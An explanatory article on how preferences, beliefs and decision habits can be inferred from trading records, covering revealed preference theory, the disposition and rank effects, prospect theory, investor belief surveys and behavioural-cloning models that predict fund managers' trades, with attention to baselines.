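# Learning Human Intent from Trading Behaviour: What Imitation Recovers and How Well It Generalises

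## What a record of trades shows and leaves out

Learning intent from behaviour means working out what people want, or how they decide, from a record of what they did. Economists have worked on the problem since the 1930s, mostly with data on what consumers buy, and computer scientists have worked on it since about 2000. Trading is a useful case for both because traders act often, every trade has a date and a price, and a wrong guess about what someone will do next can cost money. The main thing missing from most trading records is the reason for each trade.

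An investor who bought 50 shares of a company at $100 each and now sells them all at $120 could have several reasons. She may need cash for a deposit on a flat, or she may expect the price to fall. She may dislike risk and, after the rise, have more money in one company than she is comfortable with. She may have the common habit of selling stocks that have gained and keeping those that have lost. Or she may have taken a loss on another stock this year, which she can set against this gain to reduce her tax.

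Her broker would record the same trade in all five cases. The five explanations lead to different behaviour only when something changes. The investor who needed cash would keep her shares if a relative lent her the deposit, but the others would still sell. The habitual seller would have kept her shares at a price of $80. Good news about the company might stop the investor who expected a fall from selling, and a new tax rule could stop the one with a loss to offset.

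Four terms help distinguish these cases. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "on any day when a stock is up 20%, sell it with probability 0.3". A preference is how a person ranks outcomes; economists write it as a utility function and computer scientists as a reward function. A belief is what the person expects to happen. An intention is the goal or plan that an action serves, and it depends on both preferences and beliefs. For example, someone who sells to avoid a loss wants to keep the money and expects the price to drop. The habitual seller has a policy, but may have no plan behind it.

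Someone who trains a model on this investor's account could want it to predict her choices, and copying her policy is enough for that. They could also want to learn her preferences, so as to advise her in situations she has not met before, or her decision process, meaning what she looked at, what she compared and what decided her choice. How accurately they need to know her motives depends on the use. Skalse and Abate (2024) make this point in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* about methods that infer a reward function from observed actions. The inferred preferences must match the person's true intentions if the aim is to understand the person, but for imitation they only need to help reproduce the person's behaviour. Skalse and Abate also prove that behaviour often fits several reward functions equally well.

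He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy*, tested predictions and explanations separately. They had 80 volunteers trade with virtual money, compared language models' forecasts with what each volunteer did next, and asked the volunteers to rate a model's explanations. In a case involving Walmart and Microsoft shares, the model explained a volunteer's sales as profit-taking after a rise. The records showed that the volunteer had adjusted the positions, but not why. The explanation scored three out of five for how well it matched the volunteer's usual strategy.

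The question has become practical because people now let AI agents manage their portfolios. In September 2026 the broker Robinhood opened trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that over 150,000 had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version. An instruction to buy $200 of Ford stock leaves little to infer, but customers can also ask an agent to look for opportunities overnight, and what counts as an opportunity depends on what the customer wants.

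### Four kinds of record

Researchers who study trading behaviour work mainly with four kinds of data, which differ in how close they come to the moment of decision.

| Record | What it contains | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Broker account logs | Each trade in an account, with its time, price and size, from which an analyst can usually work out the gain or loss | Accounts at other brokers, income, debts, reasons |
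| Quarterly fund holdings | The number of shares of each company that a fund held on the reporting date | Trades that open and close between dates, exact timing and price, who on the team decided |
| Order-book data with trader identities | Orders as traders place, change and cancel them, including many that never lead to a trade | Positions in other markets, the client behind an order, reasons |
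| Paper-trading studies | Simulated trades, often with browsing and conversations as well | Real gains and losses |

Fund holdings are the furthest from the decision because they contain no trades, so researchers have to infer the trades from two snapshots. *Mimicking Finance* (Cohen, Lu and Nguyen, 2026) does this for 1,706 actively managed US equity funds between 1990 and 2023. It divides the change in each holding's number of shares from one quarter to the next by the earlier number plus one. A rise of at least 1% counts as a buy, a fall of at least 1% as a sale, and anything in between as no change. A fund that sold a stock in January and bought it all back in March would therefore appear not to have traded it.

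Periodic holdings reports miss a fair number of trades. Elton, Gruber and colleagues (2010), in *The effect of holdings data frequency on conclusions about mutual fund behavior*, compared quarterly with monthly holdings and found that the quarterly data missed 18.5% of the trades. Monthly data also miss positions that are bought and sold between reports. In 2024, US regulators adopted rules requiring funds to disclose their holdings monthly. The rules take effect in late 2027, according to *Millions of Investors Could Feel Unintended Consequences of Upcoming SEC Reporting Rules*, published by the funds' trade association, ICI, which opposes them.

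It is also unclear whose intention a fund's holdings would reveal. The average fund in Cohen and colleagues' data has 3.6 managers. When a fund's investors withdraw money, its managers may have to sell even if they don't want to, which is the "needs cash" explanation on a larger scale. Published objectives are of limited help. Scholl and Calinescu (2025) point out in *Learning to Manage Investment Portfolios beyond Simple Utility Functions* that funds state their objectives only in broad terms, while their managers balance competing goals that go beyond a trade-off between risk and return.

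Paper-trading studies come closest to recording the decision itself. He and colleagues logged more than 230,000 interactions over three months, including the news their volunteers read, the stocks they viewed and their conversations with a chatbot. These logs partly record the options that people considered and rejected, which a list of trades leaves out. For each prediction, the researchers listed the stocks that the volunteer held, had recently traded or had recently viewed by the previous market close. On about 27% of the days when volunteers bought something, none of their purchases was on the list. They may have found the stock that same morning or heard about it from a friend, and the logs would not record private information of that kind.

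This detail comes from trading with virtual funds, so no real money is at stake. He and colleagues name this as a limit on their findings, and the sale at $120 illustrates how it might matter. Virtual funds can't pay a deposit and virtual gains aren't taxed, so two of the five explanations are ruled out before the study begins. Dislike of risk probably has less influence too.

### What consistent choices establish

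Economists infer preferences from choices using revealed preference theory, which Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, traces to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. Samuelson wanted to remove utility from economics, since most economists then thought it was unmeasurable, and to work only from observable choices. The theory starts from a condition on those choices called the weak axiom. If a person chooses X when Y is also available, she should not choose Y and reject X from any other set of options that contains both.

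The condition is stronger than it looks. Write c(A) for the single option that a person picks from a menu A. In this case the weak axiom says that if the option she picks from a large menu is also on a smaller menu drawn from it, she picks it there too:

if c(B) ∈ A and A ⊆ B, then c(A) = c(B).

If we know what she would choose from every possible menu of a finite set of options, this holds exactly when she always picks the highest-ranked option available under some fixed ranking. Real data never cover every menu. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a utility function from a finite set of choices, and economists now use such fitted functions to predict choices from menus they have not observed. This generalisation depends on the fitted ranking also holding for the new menus.

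The theory assumes that the analyst knows which options the investor had, but a trading log records only what she did. On the day of the sale, she could instead have held the shares, sold half, sold a different stock or borrowed against the shares. The analyst has to guess which alternatives she had in mind.

Even with full menus, consistency shows only that some ranking reproduces the person's choices, and that ranking may not reflect what the person wants. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe someone who receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and picks A. An observer would conclude that he thinks A is the better candidate, but he ignores the contents and always takes the file on top. An investor who always sells whichever holding her broker's app lists first would also choose consistently, provided the order of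 the list stays fixed. Rubinstein and Salant also imagine a person who consistently minimises his own happiness, perhaps because he follows a bad rule of thumb. The ranking economists would recover from his choices is the reverse of his real one.

Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, objected more generally that choice and preference are different things. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools" he complained that economists give a person one ranking and expect it to cover her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual behaviour. He asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). An investor who sells her shares to pay for her brother's operation may knowingly leave herself worse off. Her sale is much better evidence of what she thought she should do than of her own financial interest.

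Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further. He argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. A guest who could go home stays at a friend's house for tea. On the next visit the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the guest leaves in a hurry. This violates the weak axiom, because the guest chose tea over going home the first time and went home the second time, when tea was still available. But the guest's behaviour makes sense, since he learned something about his friend from the second offer. Similarly, a client might leave her savings with a fund manager for years, then withdraw everything when he offers her a guaranteed return of 30%, because the offer makes her suspect fraud.

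Beliefs cause a further problem, probably the most serious one for trading. Beck discusses Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi, mistaking it for avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will predict her next meal badly. Models of consumer choice usually avoid this problem by assuming that people know what they are buying. That assumption is hard to defend for shares, where the buyer and the seller in the same trade may well expect opposite things. Suppose the investor sold at $120 because she expected a fall. An analyst who assumes she shared the market's more optimistic forecast has to explain the sale some other way, and may well conclude that she dislikes risk.

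Some economists and philosophers nevertheless argue that a preference is just a pattern in choices. Choices are the main evidence economists have, and this definition lets them identify preferences without a further inference. Beck replies that avoiding this inference helps little if the next prediction depends on having the person's beliefs right. With trading data, the definition causes no problems for an analyst who only wants to summarise an investor's habits or project them into a market much like the last one, but it doesn't help determine whether she would still have sold if someone had lent her the deposit.

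### Checking a model on later trades

A model that fits past trades may fail once circumstances change. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in the training data and those in which people use the model. It happens often in markets, such as when a rally ends, interest rates rise or a government changes the tax on gains. In one type, called covariate shift, the situations change but the person's way of choosing stays the same. In a falling market, for example, the habitual seller still sells whatever is up 20% but rarely owns anything that is. If she retires and starts to live off her portfolio, her policy itself changes, and her old trades contain little information about the new one.

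For this reason researchers test such models on data from after the training period. Cohen and colleagues cut each fund's history into windows of 28 quarters, trained their model on the first 20 and tested it on the last eight, without shuffling. Shuffling could have let the model train on March and September and then fill in June, which is much easier than forecasting. In a rolling test by He and colleagues, the models received only the data available at the close of one trading day, predicted the next day, and then received that day's records before predicting again. This prevents the models from seeing the future, but it is a mild test of distribution shift because the market usually changes little from one day to the next.

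The accuracy figures from such tests also need to be compared with a simple baseline. A majority baseline always predicts the most common action in the training data. In *Mimicking Finance*, this baseline is set separately for each fund, with buy, sell and hold as the possible actions, and is right 52% of the time on average. The paper-trading study has a similar baseline that always predicts no trade. The volunteers traded on only 307 of the 1,239 scored days, so this baseline is right 75.2% of the time even though it misses every trade.

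A persistence baseline predicts that people will repeat their most recent action. In the paper-trading study, it predicts that a volunteer will trade tomorrow if they traded today and won't otherwise. This rule uses no information about prices, holdings or goals, yet it is right 79.8% of the time and correctly predicts 52% of the days on which volunteers traded. A model with 78% accuracy on the same data would be less accurate than this rule, even though 78% sounds high.

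## Statistical regularities in individual trading

The persistence baseline does well because days with trades cluster. The accuracy figures that He and colleagues give for it imply that volunteers traded about 61% of the time on the day after a trade, and about 15% of the time after a day without one.

Differences between people would produce much the same numbers as a habit. Suppose that a quarter of the volunteers trade on 70% of days and the rest on 10%, and that nobody's decision depends on what they did the day before. Together they would trade on 25% of days, as the real volunteers did. Their pooled records would show a trade on 52% of the days that follow a trade and on 16% of the other days. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a frequent trader who has just had a quiet week. She will probably trade tomorrow if she simply trades often, but probably won't if trading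 is a habit that each trade strengthens. A run of trading days may also come from a single decision, with one large purchase spread over several days.

### Selling winners and keeping losers

The regularity that researchers have studied most is the disposition effect, the tendency of investors to sell shares that have risen since they bought them and keep shares that have fallen. A simple count of sales can't show it, because in a rising market most of the shares people own have gained. In a 1998 study, the economist Terrance Odean therefore compared the shares investors sold with those they could have sold.

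Barberis and Xiong (2009), in *What Drives the Disposition Effect?*, describe his method. On each day that an investor sells something, every stock in her account goes into one of four groups. A stock that she sells counts as a realised gain if its price is above the average price she paid, and otherwise as a realised loss. A stock that she keeps counts as a paper gain or a paper loss. The totals over all investors and days give the proportion of gains realised (PGR) and the proportion of losses realised (PLR):

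PGR = realised gains / (realised gains + paper gains)

PLR = realised losses / (realised losses + paper losses)

Suppose an investor holds three winners and two losers and sells one winner. She then buys another stock, which falls, so she holds two winners and three losers when she next sells, on a later day. This time she sells one of each. Over the two days of selling, she has realised two gains and left three on paper, so her proportion of gains realised (PGR) is 2/5, or 0.40. She has realised one loss and left four on paper, so her proportion of losses realised (PLR) is 1/5, or 0.20.

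Odean applied this to 10,000 households with accounts at a large US discount broker between 1987 and 1993. He found a PGR of 0.148 and a PLR of 0.098, so investors were about one and a half times as likely to sell a given winner as a given loser. Both numbers are low partly because people who own several stocks rarely sell more than one or two on the same day, so how they compare matters more than their level.

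Several sensible reasons for selling winners don't fit Odean's data. The winners that investors sold outperformed the losers they kept by 3.4 percentage points over the next year, the opposite of what we would expect if they had sold on good information. The preference for selling winners also remained strong when Odean looked only at sales of entire holdings, whereas investors trimming a holding that had grown too large would usually sell only part of it. Tax should encourage investors to sell losers instead.

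Odean's results show that investors had no good reason to expect their losers to recover, but they may have expected it anyway. *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?* (Ignatius, 1999), a digest of Odean's paper, mentions experiments in which people bought and sold as if they thought price moves would soon reverse. An investor with that belief would sell winners and keep losers even if losses did not bother them.

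In December the pattern reverses, and investors realise a larger proportion of their losses than of their gains. Odean linked this to tax, because the end of the year is the last chance to use a loss against that year's gains. A model trained only on data from January to November would therefore get the direction wrong in December, even though investors might dislike losses as much as before. *What Makes Investors Trade?* (Grinblatt and Keloharju, 2001) also found both a reluctance to realise losses and selling of losers to save tax in two years of daily records from the Finnish stock market.

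The disposition effect also varies between investors. Feng and Seasholes (2005), in *Do Investor Sophistication and Trading Experience Eliminate Behavioral Biases in Financial Markets?*, followed individual investors in China as they gained experience. Sophistication and experience together removed the reluctance to realise losses, but reduced the tendency to realise gains by only 37%. If a single preference caused both behaviours, one would expect them to weaken together.

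Recent work confirms the disposition effect and gives another reason for caution about its cause. Yeung and colleagues (2025) tracked 189,530 Chinese retail investors through the boom and bust of 2013 to 2016. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, they found that past losses strengthened an investor's disposition effect by around 10% and past gains weakened it by about as much.

Part of the measured disposition effect can also come from the type of order. A broker carries out a limit order to sell at $120 only at that price or better, so the investor sells if the price rises far enough and keeps the shares if it falls, even if she placed the order weeks earlier and forgot it. *Retail Investors' Disposition Effect and Order Choices* (De Winne, Palan and Luong, 2026) tested this in a laboratory and concluded that limit orders can bias the usual measures, though the measures still help to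 distinguish investors with a strong effect from those with a weak one.

### Buying what catches the eye

An investor who wants to sell usually has few stocks to choose from. In the main sample of *All That Glitters* (Barber and Odean, 2008), the average household held 4.3 stocks, and almost nobody sold shares they didn't own. A buyer can choose from thousands. Barber and Odean proposed that buyers consider only stocks that have caught their attention, then choose among those according to their preferences.

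The paper-trading study is consistent with this pattern. On 27% of buying days, volunteers bought only stocks that were missing from the researchers' lists of stocks familiar to them. The same was true of sales on only 8% of selling days.

Barber and Odean couldn't observe attention directly, so they used three signs of it: unusually high trading volume, a very large rise or fall the day before, and a mention in the day's news. For each group of stocks they calculated the buy-sell imbalance:

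(purchases − sales) / (purchases + sales)

For every 100 sales, an imbalance of 29.5% corresponds to about 184 purchases and an imbalance of −18.2% to about 69. High volume doesn't produce a positive imbalance by itself, since every purchase is somebody's sale. If one group of investors buys more than it sells, another must be doing the opposite.

| Investors | Lowest-volume stocks | Highest-volume stocks | Biggest fallers the day before | Biggest risers the day before |
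|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients of a large discount broker | −18.2% | +29.5% | +29.4% | +24.0% |
| Clients of a large full-service broker | −25.3% | +19.3% | +25.8% | +9.0% |
| Clients of a small discount broker | −20.5% | +17.3% | +17.3% | +3.8% |
| Professional "momentum" managers | +14.7% | +6.7% | −21.0% | +21.5% |
| Professional "value" managers | +34.6% | +4.8% | +17.3% | −17.3% |

Individuals were net buyers of both the biggest fallers and the biggest risers. Attention explains both patterns, but an analyst who looked only at the fallers or only at the risers might infer bargain hunting or trend chasing, respectively. Among professionals, momentum managers, who follow trends, bought risers and sold fallers, while value managers, who look for cheap shares, did the reverse. Both types of manager bought less heavily when volume was high.

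News had a smaller effect. At the large discount broker, the imbalance was 9.4% for stocks in the news and 2.7% for the rest. Barber and Odean had no measure of how prominent a story was, so a routine press release counted as much as a scandal. The pattern also weakens if one counts dollars instead of trades. At the full-service broker, the imbalance for the highest-volume stocks drops from 19.3% to 2.0%, so most of that imbalance comes from small trades.

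Attention isn't the only possible explanation, at least for stocks that have fallen. The disposition effect predicts that owners of a stock will keep it after its price falls, which raises the imbalance by reducing sales. Limit orders to buy below the current price are also filled when the price drops. Barber and Odean raise both possibilities, but their data don't separate limit orders from other orders.

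Newer data come closer to measuring attention but do not show what it causes. In the paper-trading study, volunteers who increased their research on a stock were 3.9 percentage points more likely to trade it the next day, after adjustment for other differences. But a placebo test, which should have given a result near zero, gave 5.1 points. He et al. therefore do not claim that the research caused the trades. Someone who already means to buy a stock may read about it first.

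### Selling the best and the worst

Hartzmark (2015), in *The Worst, the Best, Ignoring All the Rest*, found that investors are more likely to sell the best and worst performers in their portfolios than the stocks in between, which he called the rank effect. The tendency to sell the worst performer conflicts with the disposition effect, which suggests that this stock should be among the last sold. According to a CFA Institute digest (2015), an investor who decides to sell has a 26% to 31% chance of selling either the best or the worst stock. Hartzmark's data covered retail investors from 1991 to 1996 and mutual fund managers from 1990 to 2011 (Alpha Architect, 2014).

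The rank effect depends on what else the investor owns. A stock that is up 20% can be the best performer in one account and an average one in another, and the first investor is more likely to sell it. News about the company can't explain the difference, because both investors own the same stock. Tax doesn't explain the sale of extreme losers either, since The Wall Street Journal (2015) reports that the effect also appears in tax-deferred accounts. Hartzmark attributes the rank effect to salience. The best and worst positions stand out when investors look over their holdings, and investors choose from the positions that stand out. This would make it an effect of attention on selling, with little to do with how investors feel about gains and losses.

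Fund managers show the effect too, although they own far more stocks and have more time to consider them. They are most likely to sell their worst-ranked positions. An and Argyle (2020) also found that managers of US equity funds tend to sell both their big winners and their big losers, especially at funds with high turnover.

The working paper *The Asymmetric Rank Effect for Winning and Losing Portfolios* offers a different explanation. It finds that investors tend to sell their best stocks when the whole portfolio is doing badly. At other times, the preference for selling extremes weakens and shifts somewhat towards the worst stocks. Pooling good and bad periods would then produce a rank effect even if few investors favoured both extremes at the same time. The paper attributes the pattern to a change in preferences, with people becoming more averse to risk after poor results, rather than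 to which stocks attract their attention.

### Prospect theory

The best-known attempt to explain such habits through preferences is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In standard economic theory, people judge a gamble by the total wealth it might leave them with. In prospect theory they judge it by gains and losses from a reference point, such as the price they paid. The value of a gain or loss x is

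v(x) = x^0.88 if x is zero or more,

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is negative.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the two constants from experiments in 1992. The exponent of 0.88 makes each further dollar of gain or loss matter slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain, which is called loss aversion.

The investor who bought 50 shares at $100 can again serve as an example, this time of the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning investments and keep losing ones. At $120 she has a gain of $1,000. Suppose she can sell now or wait a month, during which the price will rise or fall by $10 with equal probability. Selling has a value of 1,000^0.88, or about 437. Waiting gives her an even chance of a $1,500 or a $500 gain, with an average value of about 430, so she sells. If the price is $80 instead, selling locks in a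 loss of $1,000, with a value of about −982. Waiting gives her an even chance of losing $500 or $1,500, with an average value of about −968, so she keeps the shares.

The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which exaggerate small chances. With the value function alone, a 1% chance of $1,000 is worth about 4.4, so she prefers a certain $10, worth about 7.6. If she treats the 1% chance as 5%, the gamble is worth about 22 and she takes it. Exaggerating small chances helps explain why the same people buy lottery tickets and insurance, and could explain a taste for shares with a small chance of an enormous gain. Barberis and Xiong expect it to matter little for ordinary shares.

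The explanation of the disposition effect is less robust than the example suggests, because 437 and 430 are close together. Most people who buy shares expect them to rise, and if the investor expects an average gain of more than about 0.3% over the month, waiting becomes the better choice and she keeps her winner.

Barberis and Xiong simulated 10,000 investors with these preferences, each trading four stocks, and measured PGR and PLR as Odean had. When the investors cared about their profit on each stock over the year, the result depended on the expected return. With four trading periods a year, PGR was 0.70 and PLR was 0.25 at an expected return of 6%, but at 10% PGR was 0.43 and PLR was 0.70, the opposite of the disposition effect.

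The reversal comes from loss aversion. Loss-averse investors buy a stock only if they expect a good return. After a rise, their profit lets them buy more shares without risking an overall loss. After a fall, they want just enough shares to break even if the price recovers. In one of Barberis and Xiong's examples, the investor starts with 4 shares and then holds about 5 after a rise or about 3 after a fall.

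The disposition effect follows more reliably from the assumption that investors feel a gain or loss when they sell than from the assumption that they feel it over the whole year. But the first assumption is hard to reconcile with some evidence from real trades. In *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011) plotted the probability of selling against profit and found a V shape. Among recently bought shares, investors were much more likely to sell big losers than small ones. Selling also showed little sign of a jump as a position moved from a small loss to a small profit, where a reluctance to realise losses should be easiest to see.

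The theory doesn't explain some other regularities. In Barberis and Xiong's model, an investor judges each stock separately, so a stock's rank among her holdings can't affect her choice. A value function also doesn't determine which of several thousand stocks she notices, and explaining the December reversal requires a tax rule.

A mistaken belief can produce the same trades as the example. Suppose the investor thinks her shares are worth $110 and hardly revises that estimate when the price moves. She will sell at $120 because they seem expensive and keep them at $80 because they seem cheap. *Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* (2025) supports this account with an experiment on 237 finance professionals. About a third of them showed the effect, and the main reason seemed to be that they revised their beliefs too little in response to new information.

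### Asking investors what they expect

Beliefs and preferences can lead to the same trades, so one way to tell them apart is to ask people what they believe. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, did this with clients of Vanguard, one of the world's largest asset managers. Every two months from February 2017 to June 2020, Vanguard asked a sample of clients, among other things, what return they expected from the US stock market over the next year. The researchers matched 46,419 responses with the clients' holdings, trades and log-ins. On average, respondents were 60 years old and had $520,000 at Vanguard. Only 2.5% to 4% of clients replied when first contacted. Respondents held mostly funds, so the study concerns how much people put into shares overall rather than which shares they pick.

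Investors who expected higher returns held slightly more of their portfolios in shares. After controlling for age, wealth and other characteristics, each extra percentage point of expected return was associated with an extra 0.69 percentage points of the portfolio in shares. An investor who expected a 10% return would therefore hold about 4 percentage points more in shares than one who expected 4%.

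Giglio and colleagues compared this with a standard model by the economist Robert Merton, in which

share of portfolio in stocks = (expected return − risk-free rate) / (γ × variance of returns)

and γ measures aversion to risk. Experiments usually put γ between 3 and 10. With a γ of 4 and the historical variability of the market, an extra point of expected return should add 6.25 points to the share in stocks, about nine times what the survey showed. To match the survey, γ would have to be 36. But someone that cautious who expected stocks to beat cash by 6 points a year would keep only about 4% of her money in them, and the respondents kept 67.5%. No single level of risk aversion fits both numbers, so an analyst who used this model to infer preferences would get different answers depending on which one she tried to match.

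Some of the gap comes from noise in the answers. The survey asked about expected returns in two ways, and combining the two answers raised the estimate from 0.69 to 1.18. Much of the rest seems to come from obstacles to acting on beliefs. The estimate was 0.74 for clients who replaced less than 0.5% of their portfolio a month and 1.76 for those who replaced more than 4%. Among people with both taxable and tax-sheltered accounts, it was higher in the accounts where selling didn't trigger tax. For the few clients who traded heavily, logged in often and felt extremely confident, the estimate reached 3.55, though with a wide margin of error.

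Changes in belief had little or no power to predict when people traded, but they did help predict whether those who traded bought or sold, and how much. The median respondent made about one active trade every two months. Giglio and colleagues suggest a model in which the probability of trading varies from person to person but doesn't depend on changes in belief. An investor who hasn't traded for months may therefore have changed her mind about the market some time ago.

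## Predicting fund managers by behavioural cloning

Few investors answer surveys about what they expect, so most attempts to predict trades rely on past trades. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which *Learning to Classify and Imitate Trading Agents in Continuous Double Auction Markets* (Mahfouz, Balch and colleagues, 2021) describes as learning a map from past observations to actions without recovering the reward function. A clone estimates an investor's policy but does not separately estimate the goals or beliefs behind it, which other methods try to infer.

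Training starts from a table with one row per decision. Most columns, called features, describe the situation, such as how much a stock has gained since the investor bought it, how large the holding is and what month it is. The last column, the label, records what the investor did. The choice of features limits what the clone can learn. Without a column for the month, it can't learn that investors prefer to sell losing stocks in December.

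The model converts the features into a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the model to raise the log-likelihood, which is the sum over all recorded decisions of

log π(recorded action | situation),

where π is the probability that the model gave to the action the person took. Suppose the records contain ten days on which one of an investor's stocks was up 20%, and she sold on three of them. A model that puts the probability of a sale at 0.5 has a log-likelihood of −6.93. At 0.1 the figure is −7.65, and at 0.3 it is −6.11, the highest value possible. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequency with which she actually sold. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* treats this procedure as maximum likelihood estimation, a standard statistical method. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) also gives the condition for it to work: with enough data, the clone's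 behaviour converges on the expert's if the expert's policy is one that the model can represent.

Researchers then test the clone on later decisions, usually by counting its most probable action as its prediction, which discards much of the information in its probabilities. A model that has correctly learned a 0.3 probability of a sale will always predict that the investor keeps her stock. It will be right on about 70% of such days, no better than a majority baseline, and miss every sale. To beat that baseline on accuracy, a clone needs to find situations in which another action is more likely.

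### Training on a fund's own history

In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen and colleagues applied this method to their 1,706 US equity funds. Their data have 5.4 million rows, each for one stock in one fund in one quarter. The number of real decisions is probably smaller. The median position in the paper's summary statistics is worth zero dollars, which suggests that many rows are placeholders or holdings with no recorded value.

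The label is buy, sell or hold, defined by the 1% threshold already described. Some features describe the fund, such as its size, its recent returns and the money its investors have added or withdrawn. Others describe the stock, including its valuation and past returns. Others record the stock's rank among the fund's holdings and the number of shares the fund held in each of the past six quarters. The model also receives the rates at which similar funds bought and sold, along with interest rates and credit conditions. All of this information predates the quarter that the model predicts.

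The model is a small recurrent neural network of a type called long short-term memory, or LSTM. It reads eight quarters in order and keeps a running memory, which it updates at each step:

new memory = f × old memory + i × new information.

The network calculates f and i, both between 0 and 1, from the current quarter's features and its own previous output. The value of f controls how much stored information the network keeps, from very little near 0 to nearly all near 1. After the eighth quarter, the network outputs probabilities of buying, selling and holding each stock. The default version is trained to minimise the negative log-likelihood.

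Each network learns from a single fund within one of the 28-quarter windows. In one window, for example, the network trains on 2000 to 2004 and is tested on 2005 and 2006. The window then moves forward by a quarter and training starts again. The 20 training quarters contain only 13 overlapping eight-quarter runs, so each network has few examples of how a fund changes over time, although each example can include up to 100 stocks.

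On average, the networks predicted 71% of decisions correctly, against 52% for the majority baseline. They were right less than half the time for 11% of the funds, compared with 44% for the baseline. The networks' accuracy varied little between investment styles, with a high of 75% for funds that hold a mix of medium-sized companies, and stayed fairly stable over the three decades.

### What the 71% includes

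Cohen and colleagues scored a prediction only if the fund had held the stock throughout the eight quarters that the network takes as input. A "buy" in the results therefore means adding to a position the fund already has. The score excludes the choice of a new stock from the thousands available, which is much harder to predict.

The 71% also does not show how often the networks predict the purchases and sales that managers actually make, because it pools all three actions. In the paper-trading study, a rule that never predicted a trade was right 75% of the time. The fund baseline of 52% shows that the imbalance is milder here, but much of a network's accuracy could still come from stocks that the manager leaves alone.

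Some of those holds may also come from the data processing. Some funds reported their holdings only twice a year, and Cohen and colleagues filled the gaps by carrying forward the last reported number of shares. A fund that reported in June and December would therefore appear to make no trades between June and September, even if it had traded. A network could learn this alternation between quarters with and without trades without learning anything about the manager. This is probably not the main source of the result, because US funds have had to report quarterly since 2004 and accuracy did not fall after that.

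Cohen and colleagues do not report the most useful comparison, a persistence baseline, which would predict that a fund will repeat whatever it did with each stock last quarter. If a fund adds to the same four stocks every quarter and leaves its other six alone, the majority baseline predicts "hold" for all ten and is right 60% of the time. The persistence baseline is right every time, without any information about markets, clients or companies. The network receives the past six quarters of share counts, so it could learn the same rule. It is unknown how much of its 19-point advantage comes from doing so.

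Two other attempts to predict professional portfolios did include a persistence baseline, and it was hard to beat. Izadifar and Rahmati (2026), in *Institutional Equity Holdings Prediction Using Node Affinities of Dynamic Graphs*, used the quarterly reports of 99 large US investment managers from 2013 to 2025. They measured how well a predicted ranking of stocks matched each manager's largest holdings in the next quarter, with 1 as a perfect score. The persistence baseline, which repeats the last portfolio, scored 0.889. The best of five neural networks scored 0.913, and the other four between 0.58 and 0.70.

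Scholl, Calinescu and colleagues trained a model on 1,436 US funds from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on data from 2020 to 2024. Their main measure of error came from a second network, which learned to tell real portfolios from generated ones. On this measure, the full model had an error of 0.061, compared with 0.063 for a baseline that assumed the fund made no trades. The model was better than this baseline at matching the number of stocks in a portfolio, with an average error of 15 against 23, but worse at matching how much the fund traded, with an error of 0.55 against 0.17.

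Both results show that a high score can mean little until it is compared with the simplest rule's score. They don't show how well a persistence baseline would have done in *Mimicking Finance*, because they concern whole portfolios. A manager who changes a tenth of her portfolio leaves the rest unchanged, so last quarter's portfolio is bound to be a good guess. Predicting the direction of the changes is harder.

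### Which managers are predictable

Cohen and colleagues also looked for what makes a fund predictable, mostly by comparing each fund with itself at different times. Prediction accuracy rose by about 2.4 percentage points for every ten years of a manager's tenure. It was higher when managers ran more funds at once, and lower when they had more of their own money in the fund, when the team was larger or when the fund faced more competitors. Accuracy was 5.8 points higher for funds that restricted withdrawals, for example by charging a fee.

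The authors suggest that experienced managers settle into habits, that busy ones rely on standard procedures, and that those with their own money at stake may put more thought into each decision. These explanations are plausible, but some of the differences in predictability may reflect how much a fund trades. Funds with high turnover were less predictable, and so were the largest positions in a portfolio, which the authors think managers adjust more actively. If a fund leaves most of its stocks alone, predicting "hold" will usually be right, even if the manager considered each one carefully.

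Jonathan Reuter, a finance researcher at Boston College, questioned the size of these effects when he discussed an early version of the paper at a conference in December 2025. In his slides, *Discussion of Mimicking Finance* (Reuter, 2025), he multiplied each coefficient by the typical variation in its characteristic. For the number of managers, the result was a change in accuracy of only 0.4 percentage points. For fund size, the result was −2,976 on a scale from 0 to 1, presumably because the units in the table are wrong. The directions of the effects are therefore more informative than their sizes.

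### Unpredictable trades and returns

*Mimicking Finance* claims that less predictable managers earn higher returns. Each quarter, Cohen and colleagues sorted funds into five equal groups by how well the networks had predicted them, then compared their later returns with those of other funds in the same category. They made similar comparisons between stocks.

| Comparison | Hard to predict | Easy to predict | Gap |
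|---|---|---|---|
| Funds: return relative to their category over four quarters | +0.36% | −0.42% | 0.79 points |
| Stocks within each fund: annualised return, wrong against correct predictions | 7.98% | 7.07% | 0.91 points |
| Stocks across all funds: annualised return in the next quarter | 8.71% | 4.47% | 4.24 points |

The last gap is 424 basis points (4.24 percentage points). It is the gap between the fifth of stocks with the lowest prediction accuracy, averaged across all the funds that held each stock, and the fifth with the highest. The gaps remained after adjustment for common sources of risk and return, such as company size and valuation.

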